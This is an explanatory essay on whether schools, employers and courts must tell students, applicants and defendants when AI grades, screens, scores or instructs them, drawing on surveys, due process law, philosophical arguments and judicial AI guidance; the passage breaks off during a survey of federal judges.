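# Disclosure duties when authorities use AI to judge or instruct the people they oversee

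## How schools, employers and courts use AI on the people under them

Schools, employers and courts use AI to help judge and direct the people they oversee. A lecturer can have a language model draft comments on an essay, a company can use software to rank job applications, and a judge deciding on bail can consult a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court. A disclosure duty is a legal or ethical obligation to tell the student, applicant or defendant about this use of AI. People disagree about how much this duty should require, and some think other protections matter more.

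An authority here is a person or institution with power to grade, discipline, dismiss, detain or direct someone else, such as a teacher or a warehouse manager. A bad mark matters much less than a night in jail, but the relationship is unequal in the same way, because the authority holds the records and can punish. A student does not see how the lecturer marked the other essays, and a rejected applicant does not see the other candidates' scores, so neither can easily tell an error from a fair result. Leaving is also harder than it is for a customer who dislikes a shop's chatbot. A defendant cannot pick another court, few pupils change schools over a marking tool, and an employee who quits loses their wage.

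Job applicants can apply elsewhere, but the next employer may screen them with the same software. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithm screened for 156 employers. The researchers found clear racial disparities that no applicant could have detected from a rejection letter. The vendor's own audits had missed the disparities because they used only aggregated figures.

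### Judging and instructing

Authorities use AI to judge people in decisions about grades, misconduct, hiring, dismissal, bail and sentences. They also use it to instruct people through teaching materials, shift orders and work targets.

Grading is the obvious case of judging in education, and AI is attractive here because grading takes so much reading and writing. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) considers a class of 50 students who each hand in a 1,500-word essay. A lecturer who reads every essay once and writes 200 words on each gets through 85,000 words for a single assignment, nearly the length of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Companies that sell learning platforms now advertise built-in AI grading, so lecturers may already have an easy alternative.

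Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on a randomized trial of AI in teaching, with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of private schools in Turkey. One group of teachers got a ChatGPT-based assistant fitted to the national curriculum, and over ten weeks they used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students enjoyed the classes less than the control group's students did, and found them duller and less worthwhile. Exam results did not change on average, but they fell among students whose teachers had weaker results to begin with. The control group was free to use other AI tools, so the trial did not cleanly compare teaching with AI to teaching without it. Still, it suggests that AI can affect students even when it isn't used to grade them.

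Employers use software to judge applicants, by extracting facts from résumés and matching candidates to jobs, and to instruct employees, by assigning the week's shifts or setting how many parcels to pack in an hour. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists 15 such uses, including allocating schedules, assigning clients, tracking work speed and setting targets.

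Courts use AI mostly to judge people, and less often to instruct them. The standard example of judging is the risk score, a number or category that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be rearrested. A judge may see the score before setting bail or passing sentence. As a form of instruction, some American courts use a chart that turns the score into suggested conditions of release, such as regular check-ins with an officer.

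Judging and instructing can overlap. A packing target instructs a worker, then becomes the standard for a warning if the worker misses it. An AI-written exam shows students what to learn and also measures them. The distinction still matters for disclosure because a judgment produces a result that someone can appeal, while an instruction such as a dull worksheet usually does not.

### From drafting to deciding

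"The school used AI" can describe many different practices. They fall into roughly four degrees, depending on how much of the work the software did.

In its most limited role, AI drafts text that a person is supposed to check and sign, such as a school report. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* cites figures from the British survey service Teacher Tapp showing that 39% of teachers surveyed used AI for reports in autumn 2025. A report is a judgment on a child, even if the teacher thinks of the tool as a typing aid.

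At the next level up, AI scores people or their work with a number or category, and a person decides how much weight to give the result. Risk scores work this way, as do AI detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a student's essay.

AI also recommends actions, such as interviewing a candidate or releasing a defendant with weekly check-ins. The decision-maker can still override the recommendation.

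In the most automated uses, AI makes the decision, and it takes effect before anyone reviews it. This happens in hiring. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) cites a national survey in which 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them.

An automated decision system is software that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or decision about a person. This definition excludes a tool that only drafts a school report. Laws define the term differently, and their wording affects which tools they cover.

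The degrees also overlap. A score becomes a decision when a company rejects everyone below 60, and a recommendation becomes one in practice if the person who receives it always agrees. Human review, a person's check of an AI output before it takes effect or on appeal, is supposed to prevent this. Whether it does depends on how reviewers respond to the output, and they can err in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to stop checking, when other available information shows that it is wrong. For example, a manager might sign a warning that attendance software proposed despite having the worker's doctor's note. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice that is correct.

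### What an authority can disclose, and when

The least an authority can disclose is that it used or will use AI. This is called notice, and it doesn't include how the system works or why it gave its result. An explanation adds this information and can be general or specific. If a defendant has a medium risk score, a general explanation would be that the tool counts age, pending charges and missed court dates. A specific explanation would be that the score is medium because the defendant missed a hearing last year. A specific explanation can also be counterfactual, meaning that it states which change in the facts would have changed the result. In this case, it would be that the score would have been low if the defendant had attended the hearing.

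When an authority discloses its use of AI matters about as much as what it discloses. If an employer gives notice before it screens applications, a candidate can ask for a human reader or decide not to apply. Notice given with a rejection comes too late for that, but the candidate still learns that AI was used and can ask about it. Disclosure made later, on request or during an appeal, mostly helps people who already suspect that AI was involved. General information about the AI can be given at any of these points, but the reasons for a particular result can only be given with the result or after it.

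An authority can only disclose what it knows about its AI tools, which is often not much. The OECD found that, among managers who use software to direct or assess staff, 27% reported trouble following the logic of its decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who is accountable when a decision is wrong. An employer in that position can easily tell staff that it uses such software, but would struggle to explain the reasons for a particular decision.

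Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision before someone who can change it, with the information needed to show it is wrong. A right to complain or an explanation is not enough by itself. Suppose a score used in a bail decision counts a missed hearing against a defendant who was in hospital that day. The hospital record doesn't help if the defendant never learns that the hearing counted, or if the only person who will look at the record is a clerk who can't change the score or the bail decision.

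### How many teachers grade or plan with AI

The share of American teachers who use AI seems to have levelled off at around six in ten. In a Gallup survey, 59% of school educators used AI tools in the 2025–26 school year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). The survey covered 1,952 educators in July and August 2026 (Utecht, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*). A year earlier, Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) reported that 60% of teachers used AI. Langreo (2026) also reports that use held steady over the past year (*Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*).

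Most of this use is preparation, so the totals are a poor measure of how much teachers use AI to judge students. Three surveys report the tasks separately. The most recent, Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), covered 545 American teachers in April and May 2026. Gallup's 2025 survey covered 2,232 teachers. The international figures come from the 2024 round of the OECD's regular survey of lower secondary teachers, published in *Teaching for today's world*. Ipsos and the OECD give each task as a share of the teachers who use AI, so the table converts their figures into approximate shares of all teachers.

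| Survey | What counts as use | Planning or preparing lessons | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, US, 2026 | Ever | 32% | 9% (includes written feedback) |
| Gallup, US, 2025 | At least monthly | 37% | 16% |
| OECD, average, 2024 | In the past year | 21% | 9% |

Gallup found a larger share of American teachers grading with AI every month than Ipsos later found had ever done so. Part of the gap probably comes from the questions. Gallup asked how often teachers used AI for each task, while Ipsos gave them a list to tick, and people tend to tick fewer items than they would say yes to if asked about each one. A fair estimate is that between one in eleven and one in six American teachers grade with AI. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) points to the low end, reporting that only 4% of 11,500 educators polled by the teaching-materials marketplace TPT cited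 grading.

Teachers also use AI to judge whether students did their own work. In the Ipsos survey, 51% of the teachers who had tried AI detectors relied on them at least a little for this, though most of that group relied on them only a little. The group makes up nearly three in ten of all teachers, about three times the share who had used AI to grade or write feedback. Debating only AI grading therefore overlooks a more common practice, and an accusation of cheating can harm a student far more than losing a few marks.

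Malek Ash and Senseman surveyed 2,069 American public school teachers in February and March 2026 for *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, and found that 58% had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Ipsos found that 33% of teachers worked in schools with a formal policy on students' use of AI, and 23% in schools with one on teachers' use. Whether students are told that AI helped grade their work therefore probably depends on the individual teacher.

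### How many employers hire, manage or discipline with it

The figures for employers range from about a quarter to 90%, depending on what is counted. The highest comes from an OECD survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, which asked about tools that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one such tool. The average was 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the figure for Japan was 40%. Many of these tools are not AI. The definition is broad enough to include software that only collects data on workers, so 90% is not the share of American firms that use AI to manage them.

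About 90% of the American firms surveyed had evaluation tools, the kind closest to judging, compared with 35% of the European firms and 11% of the Japanese ones. Tools for discipline were rarer, with an average across all the countries of 14% of firms having one for sanctioning poor performance, while 23% had one for rewarding good performance.

The Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, surveyed 1,908 personnel specialists in December 2025. The personnel department used AI in 39% of their organizations. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27% of organizations, while labor and employee relations, the field that normally handles grievances and discipline, was among the least common. Personnel departments used AI in 60% of very large organizations and 33% of small ones. Since large organizations also receive more applications, the share of applicants who encounter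 AI is probably higher than the share of employers who use it.

The survey that WICPA relayed found a much higher rate than SHRM's, with 73% of hiring managers using AI in hiring decisions. Both results may be right, because a manager who pastes a résumé into a chatbot uses AI in hiring even if the personnel department has never bought a system for it. But the SHRM figure has a clearer basis and deserves more weight. The nearest equivalent for courts is a survey of US federal judges, which is better discussed with the argument that a judge's responsibility for the ruling is enough protection.

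### Where people disagree

People hold five competing views about what authorities owe those under them when they use AI. The simplest is that authorities must tell people when AI judges or instructs them. A second is that it is enough for the teacher, manager or judge to answer for the decision, whatever tools went into it. A third is that notice is of little use unless people can also challenge the outcome. A fourth is that a human must decide, and a fifth is that authorities should use whichever method is more accurate and fairer, human or not. Studies can't settle the disagreement over values, but much of the dispute is about facts. It is partly about whether institutions obey existing disclosure laws, and whether people who learn that AI graded or taught them trust the result less and are right to. It is also about whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors, and whether decisions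 got better or worse when real judges and officials began to receive AI recommendations. Those who want a human to decide need reviewers who notice mistakes, while choosing the machine for its results requires evidence that those results are better.

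## The view that people must be told

Supporters of a duty to disclose AI use give four reasons. People cannot object to something they do not know about. An authority that stays silent deceives anyone who reasonably believes that a human read their work. People need to know an authority's rules to plan their conduct. And institutions that make students declare AI use should declare their own. These reasons have different weaknesses and call for different amounts of disclosure.

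### Objecting requires knowing

American lawyers made this argument long before AI. The Constitution forbids the government to take a person's liberty or property without "due process", meaning fair procedures, and the Supreme Court has had to decide how much that requires. Its usual test comes from a dispute over disability benefits. In 1972 a state agency wrote to a recipient named Eldridge that he no longer seemed to be disabled, gave its reasons, and invited him to send more evidence. Eldridge disagreed in writing, but the agency ended his benefits anyway. He sued, arguing that the government owed him a hearing before it stopped the payments.

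Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, told judges to weigh three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, together with how much an extra safeguard would lower that risk; and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. Eldridge lost. Powell accepted that a recipient could wait more than a year for a final decision, but disability benefits were not based on financial need, and anyone who eventually won got back pay. Most cases also depended on written medical reports, which a hearing would do little to improve.

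The ruling still supports disclosure. Eldridge lost partly because the agency had to tell people like him so much. Before cutting off benefits, it gave recipients its tentative conclusion, its reasons and a summary of the evidence, and it opened the file to their representatives, so they could aim their replies at the points in dispute. Powell described the essence of due process as "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it". Notice in this sense includes reasons and evidence, so an agency would fall well short of it by merely saying that it used AI.

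In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron applied this tradition to the software that American agencies used to decide benefits. Some systems ended people's benefits without warning. Others produced notices that gave almost no reasons, often because the software kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step. Colorado's system made caseworkers say whether a homeless person seeking food stamps was a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for. An applicant who lost food stamps because of the answer could hardly object without knowing the question existed.

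Citron also argued that the Mathews test miscounts the costs when software makes the decision. She cites a reading of the test by the judge Richard Posner, on which it minimizes the combined cost of wrong decisions and of the procedures that prevent them. On that reading, a safeguard is worth having in a single case if

$$\Delta p \times L > C,$$

where $\Delta p$ is the fall in the probability of error, $L$ is the loss that an error causes and $C$ is the cost of the safeguard. Suppose an expert charges $30,000 to examine the code, and this cuts the chance of wrongly taking $4,000 from a claimant by half. The expected benefit is $2,000, so a court would refuse to pay for the expert. But a programmer who corrects the code corrects it for everyone. If the same flaw would affect 500 claimants, the expected benefit is $1 million. A traditional hearing has no such effect, since each new hearing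 costs about as much as the last. The same reasoning applies to a marking tool that misreads one kind of answer, because one student who knows enough to complain can get the error fixed for the whole class.

Due process binds governments, so it covers courts and public schools but not private employers. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argued that the due process tradition should shape safeguards for scoring systems more widely, including a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on a mistaken score. Unless a statute requires private employers to provide such safeguards, the argument for them is moral rather than legal.

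The argument also weakens where no appeal exists. If a university hears no appeals against marks, a student who learns that AI marked her essay still cannot change the mark, though she may be able to take the information elsewhere. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none, although he was qualified. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on the personality tests in the applications. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment regulator. That one piece of information was enough to start a challenge, even though the employers had explained nothing. But Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants in Behm's position would have complained.

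Disclosure can also help people whom the decision does not affect. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* defends a publicity requirement, under which the public must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs it. A journalist or a union can use the fact that a court relies on risk scores, even if no single defendant can.

### Silence as deception

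In autumn 2024 a student who goes by Marie got an A for an anthropology essay at Southern New Hampshire University. Hill (2025) reports in *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it* that her professor had accidentally posted an exchange with ChatGPT in the comments, including the marking criteria and a request for some "really nice feedback". Marie concluded that the professor had not read her essay. The professor replied that she had, and that she used ChatGPT only as a guide, which the university permitted. After a second professor appeared to do the same, Marie transferred.

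Marie had a top grade and nothing to appeal, so the due process argument gives her little support. Her complaint was that she had believed a person wrote the feedback. Silence can mislead as effectively as a lie when a teacher knows that a student holds a false belief, the belief is reasonable and matters, and the teacher could easily correct it. Marie's belief mattered because a student who thinks an expert wrote a comment has reason to give it more weight. Copeland points out that feedback is one of the main ways students get an instructor's expertise applied to their own work.

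Some professors told Hill that they kept quiet about using AI because students are sceptical of it. Their silence is harder to defend because they withheld information that they expected would change how students reacted.

Whether a lecturer's silence about AI deceives students depends on what they expect, and expectations change. If everyone knew that most comments started as AI drafts, silence would mislead nobody. But only a small minority of American teachers grade with AI, so a student can still reasonably assume that a human graded their work. Teachers use AI more for preparing lessons, and students never had much reason to think that their teacher wrote every worksheet. Paul Shovlin, an English professor whom Hill interviewed, compared AI-generated slides to the lesson plans and case studies that academics have long taken from publishers. He thought the slides were fine if the professor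 edited them.

An institution can also change expectations deliberately. LibreTexts' *Transparency and ethics in using AI for instruction* includes a model syllabus entry for lecturers, which says that the course may use AI for planning and communication and that the instructor will review the results. A student who has read this can hardly claim that her instructor deceived her by not mentioning AI, but she still does not know whether AI wrote the comments on her essay.

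It would be odd, however, if changed expectations ended the duty altogether. Students would have come to expect AI feedback because so many lecturers used it without telling them, so widespread concealment would justify further concealment. Some statements would also be false whatever students expect, such as "I enjoyed reading this" from a lecturer who never read the essay.

### Planning around the rules

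Vredenburgh's argument starts from Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the court never tells Josef K. what he has done or how its rules work. He cannot defend himself, and he could not have avoided punishment by behaving differently. He lacks what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to adjust one's conduct to their rules. This involves both planning ahead and correcting mistakes afterwards, and planning depends on being able to get mistakes corrected. For example, spending two years on a qualification makes sense only if employers will apply their criteria fairly and fix their errors.

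Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to something if it protects an important and widely shared interest, nothing else would protect that interest as well, and the burden of providing it is tolerable. She argues that explanations meet these conditions in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid. Some private institutions count as such hierarchies because they distribute goods that people need.

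Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to give two kinds of explanation. People need the rule and the reasons for it so that they can contest a decision, and they need to know what generally leads to the outcome the rule rewards so that they can plan. These differ from a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would have altered one particular result. If hiring software gives higher scores to résumés that contain the word "leadership", an applicant who gets a counterfactual explanation may just add the word. An applicant who learns that the employer wants people who have run a project, and why, can run one. Vredenburgh also uses this difference to answer the worry that published rules invite people to game them.

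Even a general description of a rule can expose errors. Vredenburgh describes an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers, who earned a lot in some fortnights and little in others. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

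Vredenburgh excludes low-stakes decisions from the right, which probably rules out a weekly quiz, and she takes no position on how far it reaches in the labor market. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, raises the more basic problem that the information people have reason to want from explanations is difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging those systems by their outcomes instead. Vredenburgh would often accept a simplified description of a complex system, but she would prohibit a system that distributes serious harms and gives people no chance to learn how to comply. Systems whose simplified descriptions are partly wrong fall between these cases. A student who plans around an inaccurate description of a marking tool may do worse than one who ignores the description.

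The main difficulty for a duty to disclose AI use is that people can plan around a rule without knowing who or what applies it. A student with an accurate list of marking criteria can prepare equally well for a human or an AI marker, and if the criteria were secret, she would be just as lost under a human bureaucracy as under software. Vredenburgh accepts this, and says that her argument covers any institution whose fairness depends on informed self-advocacy. So the planning argument mostly supports a duty to explain. It also supports telling people that AI is involved when the software applies different rules from the published ones, for example by favoring longer essays. In that case, the university has to tell students before they write, because they can't plan around an explanation that arrives with the mark.

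### Reciprocity and the Northeastern complaint

In February 2025 Ella Stapleton, a senior at Northeastern University, was reading lecture notes for a business course. According to Hill, she found an instruction to ChatGPT in the middle of the document: "expand on all areas. Be more detailed and specific." She went through the professor's slides and found distorted text, bad misspellings and pictures of office workers with extra body parts. The syllabus forbade unauthorized use of AI, and Stapleton objected that the professor was using a tool he had told his students not to use.

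Stapleton filed a formal complaint with the business school about the undisclosed AI use and other aspects of the professor's teaching. She asked for her tuition for the course back, more than $8,000. After a series of meetings, officials told her the day after her graduation ceremony in May that she would not get a refund. The professor, Rick Arrowood, said that he had put his existing materials through ChatGPT and two other AI tools to give them a "fresh look". He had posted the results online for students to review but had not used them in class, and he noticed the flaws only when officials questioned him. He came to think that professors should tell students when and how they use AI. By then Northeastern had a formal policy that required users to attribute AI use and check the output for accuracy.

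Stapleton's complaint combined several grievances. Disclosing the use of AI would not have made the errors any less bad, and better checking would have fixed them without disclosure. Her demand for money was based on the idea that students pay to learn from people. Only the charge of hypocrisy supports a duty to disclose, because it relies on a rule the institution already applies to others.

Some universities now accept this reasoning. The University of Exeter's *Guidance on AI in Marking and Feedback* tells markers to be open about AI "just as we require transparency from students". Marc Watkins of the University of Mississippi wants disclosure rules to apply to students, teachers and administrators, according to Academica Group's *The case for normalizing AI disclosure in postsecondary education*. But many universities regulate staff and students very differently. At Imperial College London,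 Felix's *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* found strict policies for students and apparently no firm guidance for lecturers. Loughborough University's *Universities Tell Students How to Use AI* (2025) examined staff guidance at 16 British universities. One effectively kept AI out of marking and feedback, four allowed it under set conditions, eight offered only broad principles or advice on designing assessments, and three were silent or unclear.

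The usual reply is that students and teachers produce work for different purposes. An essay is evidence of what the student can do, and undisclosed AI use spoils that evidence. Lecture notes are meant to help students learn, and they can do this whoever wrote them. An educator quoted by TechRound adds that professionals have often been trained to use such tools, while students are still learning, and compares students to new construction workers, who get a shovel before they get a tractor.

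This reply works for notes and slides, and most of the professors Hill contacted thought Arrowood's use of AI was acceptable. It works less well for marking because, to the student and later to an employer, a mark means that a qualified person judged the work to be of a certain standard. If AI did the judging, the marker has presented its judgment as their own, which is close to what the rules forbid students to do. Academe Blog's *AI, University Legitimacy, and the New Social Contract* (2026) takes the sensible middle position that the rules for staff and students can differ but both groups must be open about AI's role.

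Reciprocity is still the weakest of the four arguments, because a university could satisfy it by dropping the requirement for students, which some people want anyway. Salisbury and Zaphir (2025) argue that making students acknowledge AI use is less worthwhile than it seems. If they are right, a matching requirement for staff would have the same faults. The argument also rarely applies outside education. An employer that bans AI-written cover letters while screening applicants with AI could be accused of the same double standard, but a court that uses risk scores has usually not imposed a similar rule on the defendant.

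A more practical argument for reciprocity is that openness on one side may encourage it on the other. EDUCAUSE Review's *From Prompt to Practice* (2026) cites research in which students said that undisclosed AI grading made them feel unsafe disclosing their own use of AI. However, experiments on trust suggest that disclosure also has drawbacks.

### Why judgments and instructions need different disclosures

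A student can appeal a grade but not a set of lecture notes. She can, however, check the notes against a textbook, ask the lecturer about them or decide not to use them. Different information helps her do these things than helps her appeal a grade.

When her work is judged, the student needs to know what happened in her own case. Useful disclosure would tell her whether AI proposed the mark or only reworded the comments, whether a person read the whole essay, and who can change the result. The University of Reading's *AI in Assessment & Feedback* comes close to this, as it calls for students to understand why staff used AI, what part it played, what it did not do and how human judgment remained central. This information is still useful after the mark comes out, as long as the deadline for an appeal has not passed.

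An AI-written instruction needs a label before anyone acts on it. If AI-written notes define a term wrongly, a student may memorize the mistake and lose marks for it months later, and disclosure after the exam will not help. She only needs to know which parts AI wrote and whether the lecturer checked them, so she can tell where to be careful. In Arrowood's case a truthful label would have read "AI-generated, not closely checked", and it might have embarrassed him into checking.

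A driver whose software sends her down a flooded road needs to know that no dispatcher looked at the route, and whom she can call. Refusing may be her only protection, and it is a weak one if she risks a disciplinary warning. The employer must therefore also give her access to someone who can withdraw the instruction. If an instruction later becomes a standard for discipline, it must be disclosed both as an instruction and as a basis for judgment. Warehouse workers, for example, should be told how the employer set a packing target when they receive it, and again if a manager uses it against them.

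Authorities also issue far more instructions than judgments, so a duty to record every AI contribution to them would be a heavy burden. Washington and Lee University's *A Framework for AI Transparency* (2026) warns against making lecturers do clerical work to track a quick brainstorming session with a chatbot. A brief label on finished material avoids most of that work.

### The threshold problem

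Any duty to disclose needs a threshold, because a duty that covered every use of AI would include spell-checkers, email filters and search engines. Every school and employer would then issue the same statement that it may use AI, and nobody could learn anything from it. Student declarations of AI use already show the problem. Salisbury and Zaphir, writing in Times Higher Education, expect the strongest students to list pages of uses and average students to admit to banal ones, while disengaged students can lie.

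If the duty covers only full automation, an authority can escape it by having someone click "approve". Such a duty would also miss most of the AI use that universities permit. For example, the marking guidance that LSE (2025) developed with King's College London and the University of Southampton covers AI-assisted marking but not automated marking. Legislators have tried to define the cases in between with words such as "solely" and "primarily", but these raise a similar difficulty.

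A better threshold depends on what the AI contributed. An authority should disclose AI use if the software evaluated the person, or if it wrote reasons or instructions that the person would otherwise take to be a human's own. A spell-checker does neither. A lecturer should disclose an AI-suggested mark even if she says she ignored it, because she saw it before deciding and cannot be sure it had no effect. An employer should disclose that software ranked the applicants even if a manager reads the top 20 résumés carefully, because the ranking determined which ones the manager read.

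Some cases remain hard, and how to settle them depends on why one thinks disclosure is required. Some of the professors in Hill's article used ChatGPT to make their feedback kinder. If disclosure is meant to let students contest their marks, there is little need to disclose this use, because the professor still made the judgment. The need may be much greater if disclosure is meant to prevent deception, since a student can reasonably take a kind remark as a sign of what the professor thinks of her.

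Whatever the threshold, the lecturer or manager usually decides whether a use crosses it, and the student or employee has little way to check. Loughborough University's *Disclosure Will Fail If AI Use Feels Like Confession* (2026) argues that disclosure depends on people feeling safe enough to tell the truth. A lecturer who expects complaints if they disclose AI feedback has a reason to classify it as editing.

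## The view that answering for the decision is enough

If lecturers and managers decide for themselves which uses of AI to mention, disclosure will be patchy. Some people think this hardly matters. In their view, a judge who signs a ruling is responsible for all of it. She owes the parties a sound decision from a named person whom a higher court can correct, but she doesn't have to tell them how she prepared it. Courts hold this view more openly than schools or employers do, and it shapes their rules on judges' own use of AI. Those rules mostly cover chatbots and research tools that help a judge prepare a ruling, rather than the risk scores a judge may receive about a defendant.

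### Why a judge might say nothing

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (version of 8 October 2025), issued by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary for England and Wales, states this view most plainly. Under the guidance, judges are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment, and AI may be a useful secondary tool if they follow the guidance. This extends to AI a much older custom about law clerks, who are often recent graduates. In many courts, a clerk researches the law for the judge and may write the first draft of a ruling. The ruling doesn't record which parts the clerk wrote, and the losing side has no right to find out. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why a judge who had software summarize a witness's evidence should owe the parties more disclosure.

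Judges also deliberate in private so that they can try out an argument and drop it. A party who could read a judge's questions to a chatbot would learn which points she had doubted and might build an appeal on them. In the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (guidelines on judges' use of generative AI), Quebec's courts accept that this secrecy covers their use of AI, so judges shouldn't give these tools draft judgments or notes on a pending case.

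The possibility of appeal also supports this view. A judge usually publishes reasons for a contested ruling, and a higher court can check them. If the ruling misstates the law, the higher court can correct it without knowing whether the judge, a clerk or a chatbot made the mistake. But this argument depends on published reasons and a right of appeal, which most other authorities don't provide. A rejected job applicant seldom gets either, so an employer who promises to "answer for" the rejection offers the applicant very little.

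The last argument is that a notice could weaken responsibility. "Prepared with the help of AI" can read like a disclaimer. A judge who includes it may feel less need to check the text, or may point to it when someone finds a mistake. The Quebec guidelines rule out that excuse by stating that no error can be attributed to the tool.

This view is the weakest of the four, because a court can both require disclosure and forbid judges to blame the software. In *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?*, Browning (2025), a retired Texas appeal judge, argues that judges' use of AI threatens public trust, and that they should address this by being open about it while keeping final responsibility. He discusses Kevin Newsom, a federal appeal judge who described his own use of AI in two published opinions, one on an insurance policy and one on a criminal sentence. Newsom called the second a "mini-experiment". He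 was clearly not trying to blame the software, and other judges and lawyers could criticize his method because he had published it.

Courts are stricter about AI use in some of the documents that other people give them. Under the English guidance, lawyers need not mention responsible AI use, depending on the context, since they answer for the accuracy of what they file. But the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, recommended in October 2026 that witnesses and experts should declare AI use in their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The difference makes sense because anyone can look up a case that a lawyer cites, but a witness statement has value only if it gives what the witness remembers, and a court can't tell from the text whether software supplied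 the memory. A judgment's legal citations are as easy to check as a lawyer's, but its finding that one witness was more believable than another has value only if the judge actually formed that opinion.

Some American judges demand more from lawyers. Browning counts more than sixty judges who had adopted orders or rules on AI in court filings, many of which require disclosure. The first, from 2023, required lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked whatever it drafted. A judge who requires such a certificate but says nothing about AI use in her own chambers could face the same complaint that Ella Stapleton made about her professor at Northeastern.

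### What courts ask of their own judges

Courts in England, the United States and Quebec hold the judge responsible for the result. They differ in what they let judges do with AI and in whether they address disclosure of its use.

In England and Wales, judges must always read the underlying documents themselves. The 2025 guidance lists summarizing long texts as a potentially useful task for AI, but advises against using AI for legal analysis or for research that the judge can't verify. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, of 9 October 2026, adds expectations for how the courts adopt and oversee such tools. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* reports that AI may not decide the outcome of a case, assess the evidence in the judge's place or exercise the judge's discretion. Judges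 may use only approved tools, and must review and verify every output they use. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the statement's promise of "transparency, to maintain public confidence". Publishing the rules is a form of transparency, because anyone can now learn that English judges may use AI. Neither article mentions a duty to tell the parties when a judge has used AI in their case.

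US federal courts let each judge decide whether to disclose AI use. Their interim guidance went out to all federal judges and court staff on 31 July 2025, and the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) summarized it in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. The guidance warns against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users verify everything the tools produce. It also recommends that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, to whom, and whether doing so would be consistent with confidentiality and their other obligations, so a judge who considers this and decides not to disclose has followed the recommendation.

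Quebec's guidelines, dated 31 August 2026, are much stricter about use. Four sets of courts, from the municipal courts to the Court of Appeal, advise their judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, weighing evidence or drafting any part of the analysis in a judgment. Judges may use it to correct the language of their texts, but not of draft judgments. They may also use it to produce a timeline of facts they have already identified, or a purely descriptive summary of testimony, if they check the result against the source. The courts' announcement, the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), describes all of these as recommendations, although one passage of the guidelines flatly prohibits judges from using AI to settle the outcome or write the reasons.

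The guidelines don't require judges to tell the parties about AI use. The closest they come is a question in an optional checklist about whether the planned use would survive a "hypothetical disclosure" without harming public confidence. It is strange not to require actual disclosure, since disclosing a use that passes this test would do little harm and the checklist already advises against uses that fail it. A more useful item is whether the judge formed her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of having done so. That record would at least give someone investigating a complaint something to examine.

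A strict limit on use reduces the need for disclosure, since a judge who used AI only to build a timeline has little to disclose. But the parties have to trust that she kept to the limit. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that several of the court's judges were already using AI in 2024 without institutional oversight. The court responded with a supervised trial, in which 22 volunteer judges took part between December 2025 and March 2026 (*Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project*, 2026).

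The Federal Court of Canada, by contrast, undertook in interim principles published in December 2023 not to use AI in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. Consultation would let people object before the practice began, though it would not tell a litigant whether AI was used in her own case. The court also treats using AI as a change in how it does justice, which the English comparison with preparatory work does not.

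### How many federal judges use AI

The best figures on judges come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Northwestern University and a federal judge in Texas. In December 2025, they emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 judges drawn from 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 replied. About 62% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, including 22% who used one weekly or daily and about 20% who said "rarely".

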